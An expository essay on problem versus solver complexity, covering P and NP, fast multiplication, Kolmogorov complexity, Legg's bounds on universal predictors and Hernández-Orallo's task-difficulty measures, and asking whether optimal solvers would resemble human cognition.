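# Problem complexity, solver complexity, and whether optimal solvers would resemble human cognition

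## Problems, algorithms and the agents that run them

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures how much time and memory any solver needs for a given problem. Cognitive science includes the study of how people solve problems. People often use methods that a computer scientist would call wasteful. Neither field alone can settle whether a mind that solves a problem well must use the best possible method, if one exists, or whether such a mind would think as people do.

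In complexity theory, a *problem* is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "what is the sum of these two whole numbers?" An *instance* is the question with one particular input, such as 27 + 38. In *Cognitive and Computational Complexity*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2019) compares this sum with 645 + 472. Complexity theorists treat the two sums as instances of the same problem, addition, and attribute complexity to the problem rather than to each instance, although most people would call the second sum a harder problem.

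Any single instance of a problem is trivial for a system that already has the answer. An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that, even for the hardest problems, someone can work out the answers to a few chosen inputs in advance and store them in a table, and looking them up then takes almost no computation. A table can't hold infinitely many inputs, so a procedure has to compute the remaining answers.

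An *algorithm* is a finite, precise list of instructions that gives the right answer for every input and then stops. A *solver* is any system, human or machine, that takes in a problem and produces an answer. An *agent* is a solver that also acts in an environment over time, so a delivery robot is an agent but a pocket calculator is not. A solver differs from an algorithm because it is a physical thing with limited memory and speed, and it may run a poor algorithm or a procedure that fails on some instances.

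### Counting steps

Complexity theorists measure running time in steps, because seconds depend on the hardware, and they treat the number of steps as a function of the input size, n. One can find the largest of n numbers by going down the list and remembering the largest so far. This takes n − 1 comparisons, so doubling the list roughly doubles the work. One could check whether any two of n party guests share a birthday by comparing every pair. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the number of guests roughly quadruples the work.

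The notation O(n²), read "order n squared", keeps the growth rate and drops constant factors, because a difference in growth rate eventually outweighs them. In an example from the University of Washington's *The changing x*, a method that takes 999n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps once n passes 999. With other constants, the crossover may come at a larger n.

The usual count is also a *worst-case* count, meaning that for each input size it uses the input that requires the most steps. An average would require an assumption about which inputs occur, and often nobody knows. However, worst cases can be very unusual. For example, certain questions about the video game Tetris are very hard to answer in the worst case, even approximately. The proof constructs sequences of blocks that encode difficult logic puzzles, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it has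 no bearing on how hard it is to play well with the random blocks that players actually get.

*Problem complexity* is how much time or memory the best possible algorithm needs as inputs grow, regardless of who or what runs it. Any known algorithm for the problem gives an *upper bound*, because it shows how much is enough. Proving a *lower bound* means showing that every algorithm, including those not yet discovered, needs at least a certain amount.

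Sometimes the best known algorithms reach the proven limit for a problem. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the textbook method. The answer has n² entries, so no method can have an exponent below 2. Kasanmascheff reported in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI gave algorithms in October 2026 whose exponent comes as close as one likes to 2.25, and proved in November that no exact method built from the four arithmetic operations can go lower.

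Lower bounds are usually much harder to prove than upper bounds. For decades, nobody could prove that a general circuit of logic gates needs more than some fixed multiple of n gates to check a list for duplicates, the general form of the birthday question, or to do any similar task. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI's matrix paper contains the first such proof, as an intermediate step that the company had not announced.

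### P, NP and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by growth rate, and the two main classes are P and NP. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning in at most about nᵏ steps on an input of size n, for some fixed k. Checking whether a restaurant bill adds up to the printed total is in P. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a given Sudoku, on a grid of any size, has a solution. Finding a solution may take a long time, but checking a completed grid is quick.

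A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Planning the shortest delivery round through a list of addresses is NP-hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a very large instance, a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the shortest route in March 2003, but other researchers did not finish proving it was the shortest until May 2004. The proof took the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, spread over many machines. It settled this instance without providing a fast method for the problem in general.

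Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that solutions that are easy to check are also easy to find. It is still open after 55 years, and most researchers expect the answer to be no. A proof that P equals NP might change less than one would think, because it need not come with a method fast enough to use (Axios, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026).

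These labels are crude. An algorithm that takes n⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ steps counts as efficient by the official definition, but no one could run it on an input of any interesting size. Pantsar defends the definition because the polynomial algorithms that people meet in practice tend to be usable. A problem's label can also change as researchers learn more. Researchers had known since the 1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP. In 2002, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P.

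"NP-hard" also does not mean "takes exponential time". Many theorists used to assume something close to that for k-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on at most k yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. The precise form of this assumption was called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power c·n·log log n/√(log n), for a constant c that depends on k. The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The running time is still far above any polynomial, and OpenAI gave no value for c.

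### Two ways to multiply

Multiplication is a simple example. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that every method needs a number of steps at least proportional to n². Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in Kolmogorov's seminar, found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than n².

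Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* demonstrates Karatsuba's method on 12 × 34. The schoolbook method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method keeps the first and last, which are 3 and 8. It then adds the digits within each number and multiplies the sums: (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 leaves 10, the sum of the two skipped products. The answer is therefore 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408, and finding it takes three multiplications.

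Saving one multiplication matters more for longer numbers, because the saving recurs each time the halves are split again. Doubling the number of digits therefore triples the number of products, whereas the schoolbook method quadruples it. Multiplying two numbers of n = 2ᵏ digits takes 3ᵏ products, which equals n^(log₂3), or about n^1.585.

Karatsuba's method replaces each multiplication it avoids with extra additions and subtractions. Spiizer and Steiner (2026), in *Long rational and Gaussian integer multiplication*, put the total number of arithmetic operations, including constant factors, at about 4n² for the schoolbook method and 10n^1.585 for Karatsuba's.

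| Digits in each number | Schoolbook: products | Karatsuba: products | Schoolbook: all operations | Karatsuba: all operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 38 | 400 | 385 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 2.2 million | 400 million | 22 million |

At 10,000 digits, Karatsuba's method beats the schoolbook method by a factor of about 18. At ten digits the two are level, and this comparison favors Karatsuba's method because it omits the work of splitting numbers and keeping track of the pieces. The programming language Python uses the schoolbook method until numbers reach about 630 decimal digits, then switches to Karatsuba's.

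The schoolbook method of multiplication is slower than Karatsuba's for large numbers, but not for numbers of the size people multiply on paper, so they have good reason to keep using it. It is also easier for people to carry out, because they work digit by digit and remember a carry, whereas Karatsuba's method requires them to store sums and differences for later use. People often do best with a procedure that is suboptimal by a computer scientist's measure.

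After Karatsuba, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that the best possible algorithm for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n log n steps, barely more than the n steps it takes to read the digits. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached that figure, which many suspected could not be improved, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to n(log n)^(1−κ), where κ is a tiny positive number. Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026), in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*, put κ at about 0.00004. Ignoring constant factors, the gain for numbers with a billion billion digits is less than 0.02 percent.

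Nobody will use that algorithm to multiply numbers. Theorists judge whether an algorithm is "best possible" by how it performs as inputs grow without limit, and a solver that only multiplies ten-digit numbers would do worse with this one. No one yet knows the best algorithm for multiplication, and some problems have no fastest algorithm.

### Machines, programs and the length of a description

To make claims about all possible algorithms, we need to define what an algorithm can do. Alan Turing provided a definition in 1936 by describing an imaginary device, now called a *Turing machine*. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. Adding memory or more complex operations can make such a machine faster or more convenient, but does not allow it to compute anything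 it couldn't compute before.

Applying complexity theory to minds requires two assumptions that no one can prove mathematically. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can imitate the information processing of any physical system. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis adds that no physical system is exponentially faster than a Turing machine. Quantum computers may be an exception, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the assumption as safe for brains, which are too large and warm for quantum effects to help. If both theses hold and no algorithm can solve a problem in reasonable time, then people can't either, at least in the worst cases.

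Turing also showed that a single machine, the *universal Turing machine*, can simulate any other step by step, given a description of that machine and its input. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, up to the limits of their memory, and the descriptions they run are called programs. A program is a string of symbols, so its length gives a second measure of complexity, besides time.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop. Pantsar illustrates the idea with a row of twenty a's, which the ten-symbol phrase "20 times a" describes completely. The description of a million a's is hardly longer. By contrast, the shortest program for the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain those results, so it is about as long as they are. This is because there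 are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of universal machine changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, which matters a lot for short strings but is negligible for long ones. No program can calculate K(x) for every x.

Kolmogorov complexity does not take running time into account. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of π if they run long enough. Making a solver faster can also make it larger. A solver that stored the products of all pairs of numbers up to ten digits could answer with a single lookup, but it would have to hold about 10²⁰ entries in memory. A very short program using the schoolbook method could regenerate the whole table.

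### When two solvers are alike

The table and the schoolbook method give the same answers, so are they the same solver? In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description that cognitive scientists still use for such questions. The *computational* level describes which outputs go with which inputs. The *algorithmic* level describes the procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as neurons or transistors.

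If a schoolchild and a computer running Python each multiply two 20-digit numbers, they match at the computational level as long as the child makes no mistakes. They also roughly match at the algorithmic level, since both multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, though Python's "digits" are far bigger. Their implementations have nothing in common. With 1,000-digit numbers, Python switches to Karatsuba's method, so the two no longer match at the algorithmic level, even though their answers would still be the same.

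Marr thought cognitive science should start at the computational level, because an algorithm is easier to understand once one knows what problem it solves. This advice is strongest if people use something close to the best algorithm for what they do. Pantsar argues that in much of mathematics they don't, and that the algorithmic level therefore needs study in its own right.

With this vocabulary, the opening question divides into three. The first is how hard the problem itself is, meaning what resources the best possible algorithm, if there is one, needs as inputs grow. The second is what a particular solver needs to succeed, including the length of its program, its running time and memory, and the effort of finding such a program. The third is how an optimal solver would work internally, and whether a person who could follow its workings at Marr's algorithmic level would recognise any of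 them as thinking.

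## When a problem is hard in itself

In 1964 the mathematician Alan Cobham opened a talk by asking whether it is harder to multiply than to add, and why. He was asking about the operations themselves, not about how hard they are for a schoolchild or for one make of computer. Turing had shown that no machine of any design can compute certain functions, where a function is the rule that pairs each input with its correct output. *Computational Complexity* (Mole, 2025) describes how Cobham extended this idea to the functions that machines can compute, arguing that their difficulty relative to one another is also an intrinsic property. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) likewise wrote in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* that numbers and functions have "an intrinsic computational nature".

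This can be right only if the choice of machine doesn't matter much, and at first sight it does. To check whether a string of n letters reads the same in both directions, a Turing machine with one tape and one head has to carry the letters from one end to the other, a few at a time, which takes on the order of n² moves. A machine with two heads needs only about 2n.

However, *An Overview of Computational Complexity* (Cook, 1983) reports that each of the usual models of a computer can generally simulate any other by at most squaring the running time. An algorithm that takes n³ steps on one machine therefore takes at most about n⁶ on another, which is still polynomial. A problem that needs 2ⁿ steps on one machine still needs exponential time on any other, at least about 2^(n/2) steps. So whether a problem is in P doesn't depend on which of these machines is used.

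This only works for machines that do a limited amount of work per step. If a machine could square a number of any length in one step, it could start from 2 and after a hundred steps reach a number with 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits, which is more than all the world's storage could hold.

Comparing step counts only to within a square also can't settle Cobham's own question of whether multiplying is harder than adding. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n steps. On a Turing machine with several tapes, the best known multiplication methods take longer by a factor of nearly log n. But Arnold Schönhage designed a machine that rearranges its own storage as it runs, and showed that it can multiply in a number of steps proportional to n. Cook concluded that either multiplication is easier than people thought or Schönhage's machines cheat. The answer to Cobham's question may therefore depend on the machine,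 although both operations take polynomial time on every reasonable one.

### A board of fixed size

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess is, in one sense, a hard problem. They studied chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board grows and without the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. Any algorithm that decides whether White can force a win in this game needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Unlike most claims of hardness, their result does not rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

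The proof uses a theorem, which Cook traces to Hartmanis and Stearns, that machines can always solve more problems if given enough extra time. In particular, some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a position in n-by-n chess. A polynomial-time algorithm for n-by-n chess would therefore let us solve all of those problems in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out.

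None of this applies to the ordinary 8-by-8 board. John Tromp has estimated that it allows about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A solver that stored the correct result for each one would need only one lookup per question. By the standard definitions, ordinary chess therefore takes constant time and is in P, as is every yes-or-no problem with finitely many instances. Nobody could build the whole table, though chess programmers have built tables covering every position with seven or fewer pieces. The exponential lower bound does not rule out a perfect, short and fast program for the 8-by-8 game.

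Upper bounds have the same limitation. In October 2026 Anthropic, like OpenAI, published an algorithm for 3-SAT that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved that algorithm and estimated that it would overtake the best earlier ones when the number of variables reached about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, which has about 2.6 billion digits.

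One can prove that a problem of one fixed size is hard by counting the solver's parts instead of its steps. Larry Stockmeyer did this for statements 616 symbols long in a formal logic about whole numbers. As Cook recounts, any circuit of logic gates that correctly decides whether each such statement is true must have more gates than the protons that could fit into the known universe. A stored table of answers would not help, because any such table can be built as a circuit. This finite problem is hard in a strict sense, but the hardness is measured by the size of the solver. Nobody has proved anything comparable for ordinary chess.

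The family of instances that is useful for studying minds may be much smaller than the one in the theorem. Mole's example is checking whether a set of sentences is logically consistent, which may be infeasible when the set can be any size but is easy when the set is small enough to fit in human working memory.

### Single instances

People also call individual questions hard, and a formal definition of this would be useful. In 1994 Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe proposed one for yes-or-no problems. The *instance complexity* of an input x, for a given time limit, is the length of the shortest program that answers x correctly, never gives a wrong answer for any other input, and finishes within the time limit on every input. The program may output "don't know" for inputs other than x. If wrong answers were allowed on other inputs, a tiny program that always outputs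 "yes" would be enough for every input whose answer is yes.

Such a program could be a general algorithm for the problem, if a fast enough one exists, or it could store a description of x and its answer and output "don't know" for everything else. An instance is hard in this sense if no such program is much shorter than the one that stores the answer, so a solver can do no better than memorise it.

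Instance complexity leaves out the computing needed to find an answer, as the Swedish tour shows. Researchers needed decades' worth of computing to establish that no route is shorter than Helsgaun's. Now a program that stores the map and the word "no" can immediately answer the question of whether a shorter route exists. Instance complexity counts the length of that program.

Nor does it make 645 + 472 harder than 27 + 38, because the same short program for addition handles both.

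More generally, a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, one fixed program length is enough for all its instances. One direction holds because a polynomial-time algorithm is itself such a program. For the other, suppose that programs of at most 1,000 bits are enough. There are finitely many of these, so a solver can run all the ones that never err and take whichever answer is not "don't know". Orponen and colleagues also showed that, unless P equals NP, infinitely many instances of satisfiability need programs longer than c times the logarithm of the instance's length, for any constant c. So a single instance can be hard in a meaningful sense, but its hardness depends on the rest of the problem, because the program must not err on any other input.

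Another approach is to generate random instances and see which take the most work. In 3-SAT, each condition concerns three yes-or-no variables and rules out one of their eight combinations, so a given assignment satisfies a random condition with probability 7/8. With n variables and m conditions, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. For 100 variables and 300 conditions, this is about 5 trillion. With 600 conditions it is about 0.00002, so almost every instance has no solution.

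The change between these two situations is sharp. As n grows, nearly all random instances with fewer than about 4.27 conditions per variable have a solution, and nearly all with more have none. Researchers call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. The average number of solutions can mislead here. With 100 variables and 430 conditions, it is still about 150,000 because solvable instances tend to have very many solutions, but roughly half of all instances have none.

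In the early 1990s Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor, and then David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque, found that the hardest random instances cluster near such thresholds. Their programs searched by backtracking, setting variables one at a time and undoing a choice when a condition failed. When there are few conditions, almost any series of choices leads to a solution. When there are very many, a bad choice soon produces a contradiction. Near the threshold there are few solutions or none, and the program can set many variables before a wrong early choice produces a contradiction. Researchers have since tested people on puzzles near such thresholds.

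But a peak like this can come from the algorithm rather than the problem, so one algorithm's poor performance doesn't show that a problem is hard. Suppose each condition instead fixes whether the number of true variables among its three is odd or even. Random instances of this problem also have a threshold, at about 0.92 conditions per variable, and backtracking programs also do badly near it. Yet Gaussian elimination, a systematic version of the school method for simultaneous equations, solves every instance in about n³ steps.

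### Problems with no fastest algorithm

Problem complexity measures the resources that the best possible algorithm needs, so it assumes that a best algorithm exists. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have none, even if one ignores very large differences in speed. His *speed-up theorem* allows any computable amount of speed-up. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem such that, for any program that solves it in T steps, another program solves it in at most log₂T steps on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so the speed-up can be repeated forever.

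The proof constructs such a problem one input at a time. Let h be the function with values 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each value is 2 to the power of the one before. Blum numbers all programs. For each input n, Blum looks at the first n programs and picks the lowest-numbered program i that has not yet been crossed off and that gives an answer within h(n − i) steps. Blum then defines the correct answer for n as the opposite of that program's answer and crosses the program off. If there is no such program, the correct answer is "no".

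Any program that Blum crosses off is wrong about at least one input. So if program 5 solves the problem, Blum never crosses it off. Whenever program 5 finishes within h(n − 5) steps, Blum crosses off one of programs 1 to 4 instead, which can happen at most four times. Program 5 therefore takes more than h(n − 5) steps on nearly all inputs.

A programmer can write a faster program with a table. Blum can cross off each of the first ten programs only once, so after some input he crosses off no more of them. The new program can store which ones he crosses off and at which inputs. Beyond the last of those inputs, it only has to imitate programs 11 and up, for at most h(n − 11) steps each. Since h(n − 5) is six exponentials above h(n − 11), the new program is far faster, even counting all the imitations. A table that covers the first twenty programs gives a still faster program. However, no general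 procedure can produce these tables, because it would have to determine whether Blum will cross off a given program later.

Blum's problem is artificial, but a mild version of the same thing occurs in matrix multiplication. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that the best possible exponent is a limit that no single algorithm of the usual kind reaches, so any such algorithm can be slightly improved on. Unlike matrix multiplication, Blum's problem has no such limit, so "the complexity of the problem" has no single value. Marcus Hutter later got around Blum's theorem by counting only competing algorithms whose correctness and speed one can prove.

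### What solvers know about a problem

For most problems of interest, nobody knows the best algorithm, so theorists often adopt a hypothesis about it and work out what follows. In October 2026 two of the most widely used hypotheses turned out to be false.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. In the list −9, −4, 1, 3, 8, for example, −9, 1 and 8 add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches the rest from both ends for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm can lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount, however small.

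The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the task of finding the shortest distance from every junction on a map to every other, given the lengths of the roads between them. For a map of n junctions, the textbook method checks, for each pair, whether a detour through each third junction is shorter, which takes about n³ steps. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can get the exponent below 3.

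There was good reason to believe both hypotheses. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) describe how decades of work reduced the running times only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n. Researchers had also proved matching lower bounds for algorithms limited to certain operations. Then Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it to get running times of n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths, and Claude checked the main results in the proof-checking program Lean.

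Theorists already knew how to translate both problems into one about sets. Given many small sets and a list of pairs of them, the task is to find which pairs have a member in common. Each set can be written as a row of D zeros and ones, so that the number of members two sets share is one entry in a product of two matrices. With N sets on each side, the full product has N² entries, but the task requires only about N²/√D of them. Computing those one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and a fast method for the whole product takes about N². The new algorithm takes N²/D^0.063, which is less than one operation per entry of the full product.

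It does this by adapting Coppersmith's 1982 method, which repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones. The new algorithm skips every branch that isn't needed for any of the wanted entries. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) shows why this saves work. In its version, each entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product of its own. The pool is small compared with the number of entries, so a single product is used in many of them.

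The main ingredients had therefore been in print for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. 3SUM itself stayed equally hard from September to November 2026, while the knowledge about it available to people and machines changed.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent would save less than 2 percent, ignoring constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The effect on what theorists know is much larger. Many problems are equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, meaning that a lower exponent for one gives a lower exponent for the other, so these now have faster algorithms too. For other problems, a faster algorithm would speed up 3SUM, but the reverse doesn't follow. One example is finding three points on a line among n points. Theorists used to think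 this must take about n² steps, because a faster method would have sped up 3SUM. That reason no longer holds, but there is still no known faster method.

The old lower bounds were correct, but they applied to a narrower set of operations than the new algorithm uses. For instance, any method for 3SUM that only tests the signs of weighted sums of three input numbers needs about n² tests. Years before the new algorithm, other researchers had shown that about n(log n)² tests are enough if each test can use six numbers and only the tests are counted.

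The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month led to a similar revision. Specialists had disagreed about the hypothesis. In interviews in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed it with Russell Impagliazzo, said he was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, felt vindicated. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) falls back on a weaker conjecture from 1990. Under that conjecture, satisfiability may take slightly less than exponential time, but never as little as 2^(n^0.99), even with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with the conjecture. Many results that relied on the stronger hypothesis still hold under the weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents.

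Cobham's claim holds in a narrower form. Hardness is defined for an infinite family of instances and a particular resource, such as steps or gates, and often we know only a range for it. 3SUM takes at least about n steps, since a solver has to read the numbers, and at most about n^1.9992. For shortest paths, the range is from n², the number of distances to write down, to n^2.9995. The range is far wider for satisfiability, because nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm and the best known algorithm is barely faster than exponential.

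## What a solver needs: size, running time and the cost of being found

A few lines of code can find the shortest delivery round through 25 addresses by trying every possible order, and almost any student could write the program. However, there are about 3 × 10²³ different rounds, so a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10 million years.

Other solvers are fast but large, or fast but hard to find. A program that gives the phone number of anyone in a large city has to contain the whole directory, so it is millions of characters long, but it answers at once and takes no ingenuity to write. A program that opens a safe with a twelve-digit combination only has to output twelve digits, so it is short and fast. Someone who doesn't know the combination would have to try about 500 billion combinations, on average, to find that program.

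"Solver complexity" can therefore mean the length of the program, its running time per answer, or the amount of search needed to find the program. Complexity theorists mostly study running time, and they count an algorithm as available whether or not anyone has found it. Karatsuba's multiplication method fits in about a dozen lines of code, but people had multiplied for thousands of years before anyone thought of it.

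### How large a general predictor must be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) works out how long a program has to be to predict many different sequences. A *predictor* is a program that receives the first digits of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next one. It *learns* the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so that only their length matters. He considers only sequences that a program can print, and measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

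Some very short predictors can learn very complex sequences. Suppose a sequence starts with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. Its complexity is about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes only about half a million errors, all of them during the tosses. A slightly longer predictor that looks for repeating blocks can learn a sequence that repeats the same million tosses forever.

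No single predictor can learn everything, because every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of each guess, and feeding that digit back before the next guess. For example, a predictor might first guess 0 and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. The resulting sequence is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern that the predictor gets wrong at every digit.

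The program that prints this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, for some constant c that doesn't depend on the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor, because the program can estimate how likely each guess is and print the less likely digit.

Legg's theorem follows in three steps:

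1. Suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n. It doesn't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence has complexity greater than n.
2. The opposite sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor.
3. The predictor's own complexity is therefore greater than n − c.

So to learn every sequence that a 10,000-bit program can print, a predictor needs about 10,000 bits itself.

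A predictor doesn't need many more than n bits to learn to predict every endless sequence that a program of up to n bits can print. Legg describes one that runs all such programs side by side and follows one whose output matches the digits so far. Some of these programs stop printing, and no general method can identify them in advance, so the predictor could wait forever. Legg's predictor therefore stores one number, h, which is how many of the programs print forever. To guess digit 501, it waits until h programs have each printed 501 digits and ignores the others. Early on, those h programs may include some that later stop, but eventually only the ones that print forever get far enough to be counted.

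Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it takes about n bits to write down. For large n, those bits make up nearly all of the predictor's length. No program can calculate h for every n, because if one could, a predictor could use it instead of storing h and would be shorter than the theorem allows. So a predictor of nearly the minimum length exists for every n, but there is no general way to find it.

Legg also proposed measuring a sequence's complexity by the length of the smallest predictor that learns it. By this measure, the million coin tosses followed by zeros are almost as simple as zeros alone. The measure is never much higher than the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, because a predictor can run the shortest program that prints the sequence and output the next digit.

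For some sequences, the two measures nearly agree. Legg constructs one by combining all predictors shorter than n bits into a larger predictor that always copies whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what this combined predictor predicts, so the predictor it copies is wrong every time. Since there are finitely many to copy, each makes infinitely many mistakes, and no predictor shorter than n bits can learn the sequence.

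However, these sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can print within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first one whose output matches the digits so far. A sequence can therefore require a long predictor only if no program prints its digits that fast, and a solver would probably never meet such a sequence in practice.

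But the short predictor is too slow to use, because after 100 digits it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to guess the next one. Legg points out that a version of the theorem still holds if complexity includes running time, since flipping a digit takes almost no time. This means a very general predictor has to be long or slow.

For every n, infinitely many predictors learn all sequences of complexity up to n. But Legg's last result is that, for any system of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a value of n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is one of these.

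For large enough n, a given set of axioms cannot prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one about such a predictor, then print that predictor. The program would only have to contain the axioms and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the predictor's complexity would then be far below the minimum of roughly n that the theorem requires. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

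Legg concludes that people will have to develop very general prediction algorithms mainly by experiment. I don't think the incompleteness result is strong evidence for this, because it concerns predictors that can also predict the sequences that are extremely slow to compute.

 

The short predictor for the faster sequences has a proof that fits in a paragraph, and what it lacks is speed.

An agent that acts to get rewards has to predict which actions will bring them, so Legg's bound on length applies to agents too.

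### The effort of finding a solver

Legg's theorem gives the length of a finished program, while *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) examines the effort needed to find such a program. José Hernández-Orallo works on tests that could apply equally to people, animals and machines. In his framework, a *task* usually generates instances at random, a *policy* is a program that responds to them, and each policy has an expected score between 0 and 1.

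A task's difficulty depends on the score required. Hernández-Orallo calls a policy acceptable if it scores at least 1 − ε, where ε is the *tolerance*. One example adapts a test that researchers gave to a bottlenose dolphin called Talon, who had to choose whichever of two panels had fewer dots. In Hernández-Orallo's version, each panel has 1 to 16 dots of varying sizes.

A program that recognises and counts the dots gets every instance right. Another program works without counting dots. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them are black. It scores 0.87 with 100 points per panel, 0.75 with 10 points, and 0.58 with a single point. Many animal studies treat 80 percent as success, so the 100-point version would pass even though it cannot count dots. At a tolerance of 0.5, a program that always chooses the left panel would also pass.

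Hernández-Orallo's first measure of difficulty is the length of the shortest acceptable policy. This is like Kolmogorov complexity, except that the program has to perform a task instead of printing a string. Running time doesn't count, so the shortest acceptable policy for Sudoku tries every way of filling the grid, and the one for addition counts up in ones.

The second measure includes running time. It is the smallest value of

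L + log₂ S

among all acceptable policies, where L is the policy's length in bits and S is the expected number of steps it takes per trial. The formula comes from imagining a blind search. Someone who tries programs in order of length goes through about 2ᴸ of them before reaching a particular one of L bits. Running each for S steps takes about 2ᴸ × S steps, and the logarithm of this is L + log₂ S. Difficulty is thus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the policy, and one more unit means twice as much searching. Leonid Levin's universal search, the subject of the next section, is a systematic way to do this.

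By this measure, a 100-bit policy that takes 1,000 steps is as hard to find as a 70-bit policy that takes a trillion steps, since both score about 110. The safe's combination contributes about 40 bits, which corresponds to the trillion combinations a burglar might have to try.

The searcher also has to check that a policy is acceptable. One attempt is enough for the safe. But if a task is random, a bad policy can succeed by chance, and it takes a few hundred trials to tell a policy that scores 80 percent from one that scores 75 percent. Hernández-Orallo therefore adds a term for the number of repetitions needed to reach a given level of confidence.

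Blind search is the worst case, and tasks often provide information that makes a solver easier to find. Suppose the correct answer is always the same long text, and the solver sees it after each attempt. A solver with memory can use the short policy "copy the text from last time", while one without memory needs a policy that contains the text. Similarly, the phone directory is easy to obtain because the programmer can copy it.

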